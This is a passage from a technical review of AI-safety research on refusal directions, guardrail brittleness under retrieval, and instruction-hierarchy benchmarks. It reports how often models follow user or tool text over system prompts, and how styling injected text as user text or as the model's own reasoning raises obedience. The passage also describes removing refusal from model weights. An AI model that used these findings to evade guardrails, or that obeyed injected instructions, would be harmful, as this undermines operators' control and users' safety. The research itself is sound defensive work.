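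Changing the input can also make a reply safer. When Saglam and Kalogerias shifted the embeddings, it typically took only two optimisation steps to turn a flagged reply into a safe one.

Arditi and colleagues also tested whether a safety policy in the prompt still works when refusal has been suppressed in the weights. They edited the weights of several models so that no layer could write to the refusal direction, then measured how often the models gave harmful replies to harmful requests. The edited Llama 2 7B did so in 79.9% of cases with no system prompt, but in only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains explicit safety guidelines. The prompt still prevented most harmful replies, so it must have worked through something other than the deleted direction. Qwen 7B, whose default prompt is minimal, showed no such protection, giving harmful replies in 74.8% of cases without the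 prompt and 79.2% with it. Further analysis suggested that the wording of the prompts did not fully explain the difference, so the two model families may also respond differently to system prompts in general.

*Minionese* (2026) summarises two of the main corrections that later work has made to the single-direction account. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions, any of which can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness, at the tokens of the instruction, and for refusal, at the tokens after it, so a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. This matters for the original method because the harmful and harmless prompts it compares differ in both harmfulness and refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still takes a difference of averages, on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, but compares prompts that the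 model refused with prompts that it didn't.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful requests, of questions that lack necessary information, and of requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly orthogonal. Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused harmful and harmless prompts. The direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Part of this similarity may have arisen because the intervention was strong enough to push both refusal rates close to their maximum.

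Removing directions revealed a larger difference between the kinds of refusal. Without the safety direction, the model almost never refused on safety grounds, but it still refused about 30% to 50% of the non-safety prompts, which were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond its abilities. The different kinds of refusal therefore only partly share a mechanism.

In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed deliberative alignment, which trains a model on the text of the policy itself. According to *Beyond Static Alignment* (Si, Sun and colleagues, 2026), the model learns to recall safety specifications and reason over them before it responds. The policy takes up no tokens in the input, but any rule the model recalls in its reasoning becomes part of the context. The recalled rule then shares attention with the user's text, as a system prompt rule does, but it appears close to the reply and the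 model has selected it for that request.

### A separate model as the checker

Developers often call a checking model a guardrail. An input guardrail judges the user's message, and an output guardrail judges the reply. Many guardrails are language models. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical guardrail prompt, which states the task, lists 16 categories of unsafe content, gives the conversation, and then asks for a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe". The guardrail therefore receives the policy and the text it is judging as one sequence.

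She and colleagues tested whether harmless text could change the verdict. Their case was retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which software looks up documents related to a question and adds them to the prompt. They took 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks and added to each the five best-matching passages from English Wikipedia. If $g(x)$ is the verdict on query $x$ and $x_{\text{RAG}}$ is the same query with the passages, then over $N$ queries:

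$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{|\{x : g(x) \neq g(x_{\text{RAG}})\}|}{N}$$

Three of the guardrails were versions of Llama Guard, which Meta fine-tuned for the task. The other two were gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, general-purpose open models from OpenAI that She and colleagues prompted to act as guardrails.

As input guardrails, the five models changed their verdicts on an average of 10.9% of queries, ranging from 3% to 24%. On average, 72% of the flips went from right to wrong, meaning that the guardrail caught the harmful query when it appeared alone but missed it among the passages. Llama Guard 4 had both the highest flip rate and the highest share of wrong flips, about 90%. To test output guardrails, She and colleagues used 54,179 replies from eight models and found an average flip rate of 8.4%. The replies weren't labeled with correct verdicts, so the researchers judged a sample of 150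 flips by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

One document was enough to produce most of the effect. As an output guardrail, gpt-oss-20b flipped in 12.4% of cases with one document and 15.5% with eight. If dilution of the policy were the main cause, adding documents should have produced many more flips. Relevance didn't explain much either. Random passages caused somewhat fewer flips than relevant ones in most tests, but more in Llama Guard 4 as an input guardrail.

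She and colleagues repeated the test on 1,569 safe queries, chosen because they look harmful. Input guardrails flipped their verdicts on about 14% of these, but only a third of the flips were wrong. In both tests the passages moved verdicts towards "safe", which made the guardrails more accurate on safe queries and less accurate on harmful ones. One explanation is that the guardrails treat encyclopaedic text as a sign of safety. Another, which She and colleagues also consider, is that they default to "safe" when the input is complicated. The study didn't examine the guardrails' internal vectors, so we don't know which explanation is right.

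Instructions to ignore the retrieved documents helped only a little. Such instructions are also text in the same sequence as the documents. They lowered the flip rate in three of the five input guardrails and all five output guardrails, but in four of the input guardrails, a larger share of the remaining flips changed a correct judgment to an incorrect one. Longer reasoning lowered gpt-oss-120b's flip rates by only about 0.5 points on inputs and 1.5 on outputs.

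The study covers five guardrails and one collection of documents, though a second retrieval method gave similar patterns. An operator can avoid this failure by checking the query before adding the documents, but the documents would then need a separate check.

### Ranking a global policy and a user-defined one

An operator may want some rules that nobody can change and others that vary between products. Si and colleagues built a system called PACT for this, using the open model Qwen3-8B. They trained a global policy into the weights, covering critical risks such as child exploitation, terrorism and biological weapons. A second policy goes in the prompt. They call it the user policy, although it mainly serves whoever deploys the model. It can define further categories of risk and assign each an action: comply, guide the person towards something safer, or refuse. For example, a medical service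 could use it to allow detailed questions about drugs.

The global policy is supposed to override the user policy when the two conflict. PACT is meant to ensure this by having the model write out a classification of the request under the global policy first, before it replies. If the model finds a global risk, it takes the action for that risk and skips the user policy. Otherwise it classifies the request under the user policy and follows that.

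Si and colleagues describe the global policy as non-overridable, but no outside program enforces its precedence over the user policy. The model learned this precedence from 573,435 training examples, most of them built around risky prompts. In some examples, the user policy was written to permit a risk that the global policy prohibits, and the target response was a refusal. The user policy is already in the context when the model makes the global check, so its tokens can influence that check, and only training discourages this.

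The training seems to have mostly worked. When the user policy permitted some content but the request triggered the global policy, 99.4% of replies were safe on a test set that Si and colleagues built, and 83.3% were safe on CoSApien, a public test set. The lower figure is probably based on about a dozen replies, since only about 7% of queries triggered the global policy and CoSApien had 179 usable queries. Both figures exclude any harmful requests that the global check missed.

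For requests that did not trigger the global policy, Si and colleagues used a score that combines helpfulness and agreement with the user policy, up to a maximum of 1. On their own test set, PACT's advantage came from requests where the policy was to comply. It scored 0.885 on these, while the next best model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.541. Where the policy was to guide, PACT scored 0.228 and gpt-oss-20b scored 0.309.

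Si and colleagues also trained a version that replied without first writing out the classification. Its overall score for following user policies fell from 0.557 to 0.234 on their test set, but only from 0.680 to 0.640 on CoSApien. Under the global policy alone, the share of safe replies fell from 95.9% to 92.7%. The trained policy therefore depended less on the written steps than the policy in the prompt did, though unsafe replies still rose from 4.1% to 7.3%. Si and colleagues acknowledge that when the model does write out the steps, a wrong label at the first step carries through to every later one.

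## How often a user's instruction beats the system prompt

A model may break a rule in its system prompt because it followed a conflicting user instruction, because it is unable to follow the rule, or because it failed to apply the rule among a dozen others. To count failures of the first kind, called hierarchy failures, researchers need conflicts in which the reply shows which instruction the model followed, and controls for the other explanations.

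### A fair test

Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, combined 100 ordinary writing tasks with six pairs of formatting rules. The two rules in a pair exclude each other, and a program can check both. One pair asks for at least 10 sentences or fewer than five. The others concern English or French, capitals or lowercase, at least 300 words or fewer than 50, including or avoiding two keywords, and using the word "like" at least five times or fewer than twice. For the task of writing a blog post about a trip to Japan, the conditions are:

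| Condition | System message | User's message |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | empty | task, at least 10 sentences |
| Both in one role | empty | task, at least 10 sentences, fewer than 5 sentences |
| Separated | at least 10 sentences | task, fewer than 5 sentences |
| Separated, swapped | fewer than 5 sentences | task, at least 10 sentences |
| Task repeated | task, at least 10 sentences | task, fewer than 5 sentences |
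| Emphasised | "You must always follow this constraint", at least 10 sentences | task, fewer than 5 sentences |

The "alone" condition checks that the model can write ten sentences when no other instruction conflicts. Putting both rules in one role shows which length the model tends to produce when roles don't set a priority. In the "separated" condition, a reply of twelve sentences counts as following the system, a reply of three as following the user, and a reply of seven as following neither.

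Geng and colleagues swap the rules in every conflict condition because a preference for one rule can look like respect for rank. Suppose a model ignores roles and always writes long posts. It passes every time the system asks for a long post and fails every time the system asks for a short one, which averages to 50%. They write $R_1$ for the share of replies that satisfy only the system's rule and $R_2$ for the share that satisfy only the user's, and define a priority adherence ratio:

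$$\mathrm{PAR} = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

A model that ignores both role and position scores 50% on this ratio, regardless of which outputs it tends to produce. A score below 50% means the model follows the user's rule more often than the system's.

The "alone" condition is a weak baseline because it puts the rule in the user's message. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (Mu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's ability to follow such rules in the user's message does not always carry over to the system message. Some of the shortfall under conflict could therefore come from models following system messages less well even when the user doesn't contradict them. A better baseline keeps the system's rule and removes only the user's. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (Moon, Hwang and Jung, 2026) uses this baseline in a benchmark of 78,894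 test cases, which also varies the languages of the competing instructions while keeping the conflict the same.

### Results for six models from 2024

Geng and colleagues ran all 1,200 combinations of task, pair and direction on six models, using both short and longer versions of the prompts. The longer versions changed individual scores, but the failures were just as clear. The table gives the percentage of replies that satisfied only the system's rule. For "alone", it gives the percentage that satisfied the single rule. The last column averages the three conflict conditions over short and long prompts, and the other columns cover short prompts only.

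| Model | Alone | Separated | Task repeated | Emphasised | Average under conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 10.8 | 10.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 4.9 | 31.7 | 16.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 14.5 | 32.6 | 29.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 54.2 | 49.4 | 45.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 31.3 | 63.8 | 40.8 |

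Balp-Straffon and colleagues found a similarly low rate for Llama-3.1-8B in their study of eight models and 41 conflicts, so the low figure is not specific to these prompts.

Some of the failures were replies that satisfied neither rule. Geng and colleagues report priority adherence ratios of 14.4% for Qwen, 23.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 47.5% for GPT-4o mini. If these ratios come from the same replies as the "separated" column, the models followed only the user's rule in about 60%, 66% and 47% of replies, respectively. All three ratios are below 50%, so a rule in the system message did worse than it would have in a model that ignored role and position.

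Proximity to the task can't be the main reason models follow the user's rule over the system's. The "task repeated" condition puts the system's rule right next to the task, as the user's rule already is, yet five of the six models then followed the system less often. The user's message still came last, however, so this experiment doesn't separate the effects of its role and its position.

The models rarely mentioned the conflict between the system prompt and the user's instruction. Llama-3.1-70B mentioned it most often, in 20.3% of replies, and Qwen least, in 0.1%. GPT-4o mentioned it in 12.0%, or about 144 replies. Calculated from the reported percentages, 69 of these followed the system prompt, one followed the user and 74 followed neither. Geng and colleagues think this pattern probably comes from OpenAI's instruction hierarchy training. The Llama models followed the user more often than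 the system prompt even after mentioning the conflict.

In an earlier version of the study, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) labelled the two rules in the prompt and told the model which one to follow if they conflicted. Llama-3.1-70B then followed the higher-priority rule in 75.8% of replies when this guidance was in the system message and 79.7% when it was in the user's message, up from 14.2% without it. GPT-4o rose from 47.0% to 71.4% and 75.1%, respectively. The two smallest models started lower and improved considerably, but reached only 37% to 54%. Most of the models could therefore apply a priority stated in the text, but the role tags alone did not convey it reliably.

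### Preferences for certain rules and sources

The condition with both rules in one role shows how strongly a model prefers one of them. Geng and colleagues measure this as constraint bias:

$$\mathrm{CB} = \frac{R_{c1} - R_{c2}}{R_{c1} + R_{c2}}$$

Here $R_{c1}$ and $R_{c2}$ are the shares of replies that satisfy each rule. If a model wrote at least ten sentences in 72% of replies and fewer than five in 8%, its bias would be 64/80, or 0.8. Such a model would tend to write long replies whether the system prompt or the user asked for them.

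The measured biases often exceeded 0.5 in size. All six models were biased towards lowercase over capitals, more sentences over fewer, and avoiding keywords over including them. Geng and colleagues suggest that the lowercase bias reflects how common lowercase is in the training text. Other biases differed between models. Qwen was strongly biased towards replies under 50 words, while Llama-3.1-8B was biased towards replies over 300.

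Bias doesn't explain every failure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had little preference about word count, yet it still failed to prioritize the system prompt's limit. In general, the models prioritized the system prompt over the user's instruction more often when the choice was between two categories, such as English and French, than when they had to keep count while writing.

Geng and colleagues then put both rules in one user message and attributed each to a different source. The pairs of sources were a chief executive and an intern, a publication in *Nature* and a personal blog, and a majority and a minority of experts. They varied the order of the rules and which rule came from the more authoritative source. The table gives the priority adherence ratio as a percentage.

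| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | Journal over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6 | 32.4 | 36.8 | 62.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5 | 70.0 | 73.2 | 77.8 |

Every social framing scored higher than the system role, and Geng and colleagues conclude that social hierarchies learned from ordinary text influence models more than the system/user division does. But a score below 50% means that the model followed the lower-ranked source more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only 32.4% for the executive, so it followed the intern about twice as often. All three models clearly favored the intended side only under the majority framing.

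Part of the gap could also come from the layout of the tests, because the social tests put both rules in one message, while the system test puts them in separate messages in a fixed order. Even so, a few words about expert agreement gave a rule an advantage that the system tag did not.

### Failures without a conflict

A model can also break system prompt rules even when no other instruction conflicts with them. Mu and colleagues took the system prompt of a real choose-your-own-adventure game and added between 1 and 20 rules, each requiring a specific output under a specific condition. Preset user messages triggered the rules, and simple functions checked the replies. The test had no conflicting instructions, adversarial inputs, tools or long contexts. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 all followed a few rules reasonably well, but their pass rates approached zero as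 the number of rules grew.

Real system prompts often contain several rules. Mu and colleagues found an average of 5.1 in those they collected from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, two platforms where users share custom assistants. If a long prompt fails when a user contradicts one of its rules, the cause may be the number of rules. Having too many rules may also explain why Peng and colleagues saw fewer refusals as the system prompt listed more forbidden topics.

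Overload and conflict seem to be partly separate problems. OpenAI's o3-mini, which works through intermediate steps before it answers, did particularly well on the game and on a test with irrelevant demonstrations in the context. Both require the model to find the relevant rule and ignore other material. Its advantage over GPT-4o was smaller on two tests in which the user opposes the system's rules.

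DeepSeek R1, also a reasoning model, did poorly on many of the tests. Mu and colleagues note that its published chat template puts the system message at the front of the conversation with no token to identify it. They take this as a sign that DeepSeek did not give system prompts much priority. Without a system tag, a model has to infer which text is the system message from its wording and position, although R1's training may matter just as much as its template.

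Mu and colleagues also tried to strengthen the system prompt while the model generated its reply. One method, split-softmax, increases the attention weights on the system message's tokens. It brought little improvement in any configuration they tried. Another, classifier-free guidance, computes each token's score with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference:

$$s = s_{\text{without}} + \gamma\,(s_{\text{with}} - s_{\text{without}})$$

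Setting $\gamma$ to 1 leaves the model unchanged. Suppose "The" scores 4 points higher than "La" without the instruction to reply in French, and 1 point higher with it. The instruction shifts the difference by 3 points, but "The" still scores higher. Setting $\gamma$ to 1.5 increases the shift to 4.5 points, so "La" scores half a point higher than "The".

This method consistently improved Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so the system prompt was already pushing that model's output in the right direction, but too weakly. The method did little for a version that Mu and colleagues had trained on pairs of good and bad replies. That training was among their most effective interventions, and the resulting model beat GPT-4o mini on every benchmark they used.

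### Conflicts that arrive through tools

Later benchmarks extend the test to text from tools. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) describes IHEval (2025) as covering system messages, user messages, conversation history and tool outputs. IHEval supplies tool calls and their results as ready-made messages, so the model under test never chooses a tool itself.

McCauley and colleagues at the security firm HiddenLayer added simulated coding, shopping and health-support agents. In these simulations, the model decides which tools to call, and the effects of one call persist into the next. The benchmark has 499 conflicts between the system prompt and the user, and 1,824 between the user and text returned by a tool. The models averaged over 96% on 365 controls without a conflict, so few of the failures come from a general inability to do the tasks.

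They tested 32 configurations, some of which were the same model with different reasoning settings, and ran each scenario five times. The scores below are the percentages of conflicts in which the model followed the higher-ranked requirement, with each category of requirement weighted equally.

| Configuration | System against user | User against tool | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3 | 97.2 | 97.8 |
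| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5 | 97.0 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 96.5 |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning | 92.7 | 61.2 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 56.4 | 57.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 | 32.9 |
| Mean of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 | 77.1 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score and Qwen 3 had the lowest. Grok 4.20 usually followed the system prompt when a user's instruction conflicted with it, but did so much less reliably when the conflicting text came from a tool, so the two kinds of conflict need separate scores.

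How often the models followed the system prompt also depended on the rule. When user instructions conflicted with it, the models followed restrictions on topic and opinion in 93.8% of cases, but a ban on all tool calls in only 53.2%. When the conflicting instructions came from tool outputs, the models protected confidential information in 80.3% of cases, but kept the required reply format in only 49.8%. A model that resists a dangerous action may therefore still follow an instruction in a web page to change the language of its answer.

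McCauley and colleagues also varied the wording of the system's rule. On 99 matched scenarios, a plainly stated rule held in 78.3% of cases. Adding clauses that closed loopholes and told the model to ignore attempts to override the rule raised this to 93.2%. Both versions had the system tag, so the extra 14.9 points came from the wording. A third version also prescribed the exact refusal, and the rate fell to 85.0%, but under this version a reply passed only if it included that refusal.

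Formatting an instruction in a tool's text so that it appeared to lie outside the tool's output also affected mean compliance, lowering it from 75.4% to 69.6%. Where the model places the boundary between sources therefore depends partly on how the text looks.

A model can pass a test in this benchmark without doing the user's task, because a refusal can satisfy a prohibition. McCauley and colleagues checked 10,000 passing replies from the tool conflicts and judged 79% fully complete, with another 17% substantially complete. A language model judged some of the scenarios, but its verdicts matched human labels in all 300 cases the researchers checked.

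### More than two ranks

Agents can receive instructions from many sources, but chat templates have only a few roles. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote each instruction's rank into the text and told the model that lower numbers take priority. Their benchmark, ManyIH-Bench, has 427 coding tasks and 426 instruction-following tasks, with up to 12 ranks. The conflicting instructions are all in a single message, so the benchmark tests whether models can apply a stated ranking, not whether they respect role tags.

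Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 42.7%, and GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%. These scores are low partly because a model passes a task only if it satisfies every winning instruction, and the instruction-following tasks have an average of 12.8. A model that satisfied each one independently with a probability of 93% would pass only about 40% of those tasks.

In the coding tasks, Zhang and colleagues added ranks while keeping the number of winning instructions fixed, and accuracy still fell, so overload alone does not explain the results. The notation also mattered. When they switched to a scheme in which the higher number wins, the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped by more than 8%. Some models behaved differently when the numbers changed, even though the order of the ranks stayed the same.

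### Developers' scores and newer models

Developers publish their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Zhang and colleagues cite OpenAI's self-reported score of over 99% for GPT-5 on conflicts between two ranks. The benchmark results above came from university researchers or HiddenLayer. On McCauley and colleagues' conflicts between system and user, the later GPT-5.2 scored 90.8% with medium reasoning. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's figure, because the models and the tests both differ, but a score near 100% on a developer's test doesn't guarantee a similar score on other tests.

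Comparing old and new benchmarks can also exaggerate progress. GPT-4o prioritized the system prompt in 47.0% of the basic conflicts in Geng and colleagues' benchmark, but in 85.7% of the conflicts in McCauley and colleagues' newer one. The two groups may have used different versions of GPT-4o, but the tests also differ in difficulty. Many of the newer benchmark's scenarios forbid something, so the model can pass by refusing, while Geng and colleagues required a reply that satisfied the system prompt's rule.

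In McCauley and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o failed to follow the system prompt over a conflicting user instruction in 14.3% of cases, compared with 1.7% for GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning. These failures have become rare in the best models tested, at least in single exchanges, but the open-weight models failed in 21.4% of these conflicts on average, and GLM 4.7 Flash failed in 43.6%.

Reasoning settings account for part of the difference. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 failed in 6.0% of conflicts with users. When tool outputs conflicted with the reply's format, it preserved the format in only 43.3% of cases, compared with 87.6% at medium reasoning. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models that McCauley and colleagues tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The team used a later model, GPT-5.6 Terra, only as the judge, so the results don't show whether the newest models still fail in these ways.

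## How the network represents who is speaking and which instruction wins

When a model follows the user instead of its system prompt, the network's vectors for an instruction may resemble those of text under a different tag, so that its source is misidentified. Or the network may have represented both sources correctly but given the operator's instruction no priority. The reply doesn't show which happened. Clearer marking of sources would help with the first problem, while the second calls for more training on conflicting instructions.

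### A probe that can learn only the tag

Ordinary conversations are poor training data for a role probe because the wording changes along with the tag. Users ask short questions and assistants write long, tidy answers, so a classifier could do well without using the tags. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) shows how much wording can reveal by re-examining probes that Chen and colleagues (2024) trained on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a conversation. Those probes reached accuracies of 0.91 to 0.98, but a classifier given only counts of short word and letter sequences did almost as well. The published accuracies therefore neither establish nor rule out that the model represents its user.

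Ye and colleagues kept the wording constant. They took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from two collections of web text and put each one inside five kinds of tag in turn: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. (Reasoning tags enclose the working that some models write before they answer.) Some templates push the passage further along the sequence, so they added random filler elsewhere to keep positions comparable. At each layer they then fitted a classifier to the vectors of the passage's tokens, leaving out the tags themselves. For a token with vector $h$, the probability it gives to role $r$ is:

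$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_r \cdot h + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'})}$$

Each role has its own direction $w_r$ and offset $b_r$. Ye and colleagues call the probability for the user role "Userness", and name the others "Systemness", "Toolness" and so on. Every passage appears equally often under every tag, so a classifier that used only the wording would be right one time in five. Ye and colleagues kept only probes with high accuracy on new web text, so the tags can be detected in the network's representations even when the wording gives no clue.

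*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) similarly places the same text in an assistant, user or system message. It describes a direction, the "self-index", that marks a message as the model's own.

### Text that sounds like another role

Ye and colleagues then applied the probes in gpt-oss-20b to a real conversation about growing tomatoes. They ran the conversation with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table gives the average probe reading, in percent, for each kind of text's original role.

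| Text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's questions | 74 | 75 | 82 |
| Model's reasoning | 85 | 83 | 85 |
| Assistant's answers | 96 | 92 | 92 |

Removing the tags changed almost nothing. Inside user tags, the reasoning still read as 85% reasoning and only 2% user.

They repeated the test on four models with 200 conversations, this time putting the text inside tool tags. Here are the average readings for the users' messages, in percent.

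| Model | Userness, user tags | Userness, tool tags | Toolness, user tags | Toolness, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7 | 87.6 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2 | 85.2 | 3.8 | 10.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1 | 78.7 | 5.3 | 18.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6 | 75.7 | 4.1 | 19.5 |

The network represents text that sounds like a user as 76% to 88% "user", even when it is tagged as tool output. This pattern held from the early layers onwards.

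In all four models, the probes classified user-style text as user and assistant-style text as assistant, although they had never seen either style under a matching tag. This is better explained by the networks representing style and tags along overlapping directions than by an accident of the probe. Chat messages differ from web text, so their vectors might have a stray component along one of the probe's directions, but there would be no reason for that component to match the right role. The overlap between style and tags is one of the premises behind the claim of competition for a shared subspace.

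The tool tag still raised Toolness by 6 to 15 points in every model, so these results don't show that the tag's information is lost. Userness in gpt-oss-20b fell from 99.7% to 87.6%, which cuts the odds of "user" against everything else from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1, though the conversion is rough because the percentages are averages over tokens. The network may also record the tag along directions that a probe trained on web text gives little weight. Training a probe only on user-style text, half of it in user tags and half in tool tags, would test for that. If the probe could tell the two apart, the source would still be available to later layers, even where Userness was high.

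### Does the reading predict what the model does?

In 1,000 trials, gpt-oss-20b had to summarise a web page that contained an instruction the user had not given. The instruction was always the same, but the text around it came in 212 versions, some of which presented it as the user's. Ye and colleagues measured Userness on the instruction's tokens before the model replied. The model obeyed the instruction in 2% of the trials with the lowest Userness and 70% of those with the highest.

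Presenting an instruction as the user's might make it more effective for reasons unrelated to Userness. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that includes the role the surrounding text claimed. With $p$ for the probability of obedience and $u$ for Userness between 0 and 1, it is:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -2.16 + 6.01\,u + 0.84\,[\text{claims user}] - 0.64\,[\text{claims tool}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the text makes that claim and 0 otherwise. For text that claims to be the assistant's, the chance of obedience rises from 17% at a Userness of 0.1 to 70% at 0.5. Claiming to be the user raises the chance only as much as a 0.14 increase in Userness does. Userness therefore helps predict obedience beyond what the claim alone predicts.

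A second experiment used text that imitated the model's own reasoning. Across 626 attempts, success rose from 9% at the lowest reasoning readings to 90% at the highest. When Ye and colleagues had another model reword the imitations while keeping the argument, average success across six models fell from 61% to 10%, and the average reasoning reading in gpt-oss-20b fell from 79% to 29%. Silly arguments worked about as well as plausible ones, so the quality of the argument can't have mattered much.

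Ye and colleagues conclude that misreading the role causes the obedience. The rewording shows that style has a causal effect on obedience, but not that the effect runs through the role directions, because new wording also changes many other things in the residual stream. Showing this would require changing the role reading inside the network while keeping the text the same.

### A re-test against matched harmless prompts

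In October 2026, Gupta and Tembey compared five detection methods, including an adapted version of the role probe. Ye and colleagues had used the original probe to measure how much an instruction in a tool message read as user text. Gupta and Tembey instead put outside content in a user message, below the user's real task, and measured how much that content read as system text. They call their adaptation exploratory.

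Their harmless prompts had the same system message, layout and field names as the attacks, so a probe couldn't separate the groups by recognising the template. The measure is again the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of the other.

| Model | Obeyed attacks against harmless prompts | Ignored attacks against harmless prompts | All attacks against harmless prompts |
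|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.707 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.802 | 0.757 | 0.770 |

Both outcome columns use the same 1,000 harmless prompts. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of attacks of each kind (800 obeyed and 1,200 ignored on Qwen, 569 and 1,431 on Gemma).

None of these figures compares obeyed attacks directly with ignored ones. A value of 0.822 means that an obeyed attack outscored, on average, 82% of the harmless prompts, and 0.631 means that an ignored one outscored 63%. These averages don't determine the direct AUC, which is the share of pairs in which an obeyed attack outscores an ignored one. If every obeyed attack outscores exactly 82% of the harmless prompts and every ignored attack outscores 63%, the direct AUC is 1. If instead 70% of the ignored attacks outscore 85% of the harmless prompts and the rest outscore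 only 12%, their average is still about 63%, but the direct AUC is 0.3.

The second case is contrived, and the ordering on both models fits the account of Ye and colleagues but supports it only weakly, especially on Gemma, where the gap is only 0.046. The attacks are also confounded, because Gupta and Tembey replaced some that failed with successful variants containing added text that presented the instruction as authoritative. These variants make up 53 of the 800 obeyed attacks on Qwen and 234 of the 569 on Gemma. The added text could raise both the system reading and obedience without the first causing the second.

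Gupta and Tembey describe *BASIS*, a study by Qin and colleagues (2026) whose detector perfectly separated attacks from harmless prompts. The same detector score reached an AUC of only 0.707 when used to separate successful attacks from failed ones.

### Position as the signal for "system"

Ye and colleagues examined the system role only in gpt-oss-20b, where it behaves differently from the other roles. System text has no obvious style, but a system prompt nearly always comes first. The researchers took 200 conversations, removed all the tags, shuffled the turns, and inserted the model's standard system prompt at token 100 with its correct tags.

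The probes' system reading, or Systemness, was nearly 100% for the untagged text at the start and fell almost steadily with position. The real system prompt at token 100 scored about 5%, much like the untagged text just before it. When Ye and colleagues put the system prompt at the start instead, Systemness still fell quickly with position. The probes can't have learned to link Systemness with position from their training data, where each passage appeared at the same positions under every tag, so the link must come from the network.

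The experiment supports the claim that position contributes to the system reading in this model, but not a general rule about how far down a system prompt an instruction remains effective. It used one prompt, which had presumably always appeared at the very start of the model's input during training. Text before any tag is also unusual input for a chat model, and operators of gpt-oss normally put their instructions in a developer message, a role the probes don't cover. Ye and colleagues propose that long system prompts lose priority because rules far down in them hardly register as system rules, though dilution of attention is a rival explanation.

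Ye and colleagues also tested whether the readings predict which instruction wins in ordinary conflicts that involve no imitation. They fitted simple classifiers to 160 conflicts between system and user from the *Control Illusion* prompts.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ratio of Systemness to Userness | 0.74 |
| Average size of the vectors | 0.60 |
| Number of tokens | 0.59 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.52 |

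The role ratio does best, but with 160 conflicts the margin of error on 0.74 is roughly ±0.08 (assuming both outcomes were about equally common). The comparison also lacks an important baseline that predicts the winner from the two rules alone. When rules conflict, models follow some much more often than others, so knowing that a conflict is about capital letters, for example, may predict the winner quite well.

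### Forty-one conflicts and a control for the channel

The study by Balp-Straffon and colleagues, published in August 2026, includes that baseline. It uses 41 pairs of incompatible rules about language, format, tone and similar features, all of which a program can check. The study tests each pair in both directions, so each rule appears in the system message half the time. With 50 tasks and five wordings each for the system's rule and the user's, this comes to 114,800 prompts per model, including controls.

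When only one rule was present, all eight models followed it at least 94% of the time, whether it was in the system message or the user's. When the two messages conflicted, the models followed the system message in 10% to 96% of replies, a spread that their ability to follow a single rule can't explain.

To isolate the effect of the system channel, Balp-Straffon and colleagues put both rules in a single user message and measured how often the model followed the first. They subtracted this from how often the model followed the same rule when it was in the system message and the other rule was in the user message. A positive difference means the system channel helps.

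| Model | Difference | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 | respects the hierarchy |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | respects the hierarchy |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 | respects the hierarchy |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 | no effect |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 | no effect |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 | against the hierarchy |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 | against the hierarchy |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 | against the hierarchy |

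The result for Gemma-3-27B follows from its chat template, which has no system role and adds the system text to the user's turn. Within the Gemma 4 family, the benefit of the system channel grows with model size.

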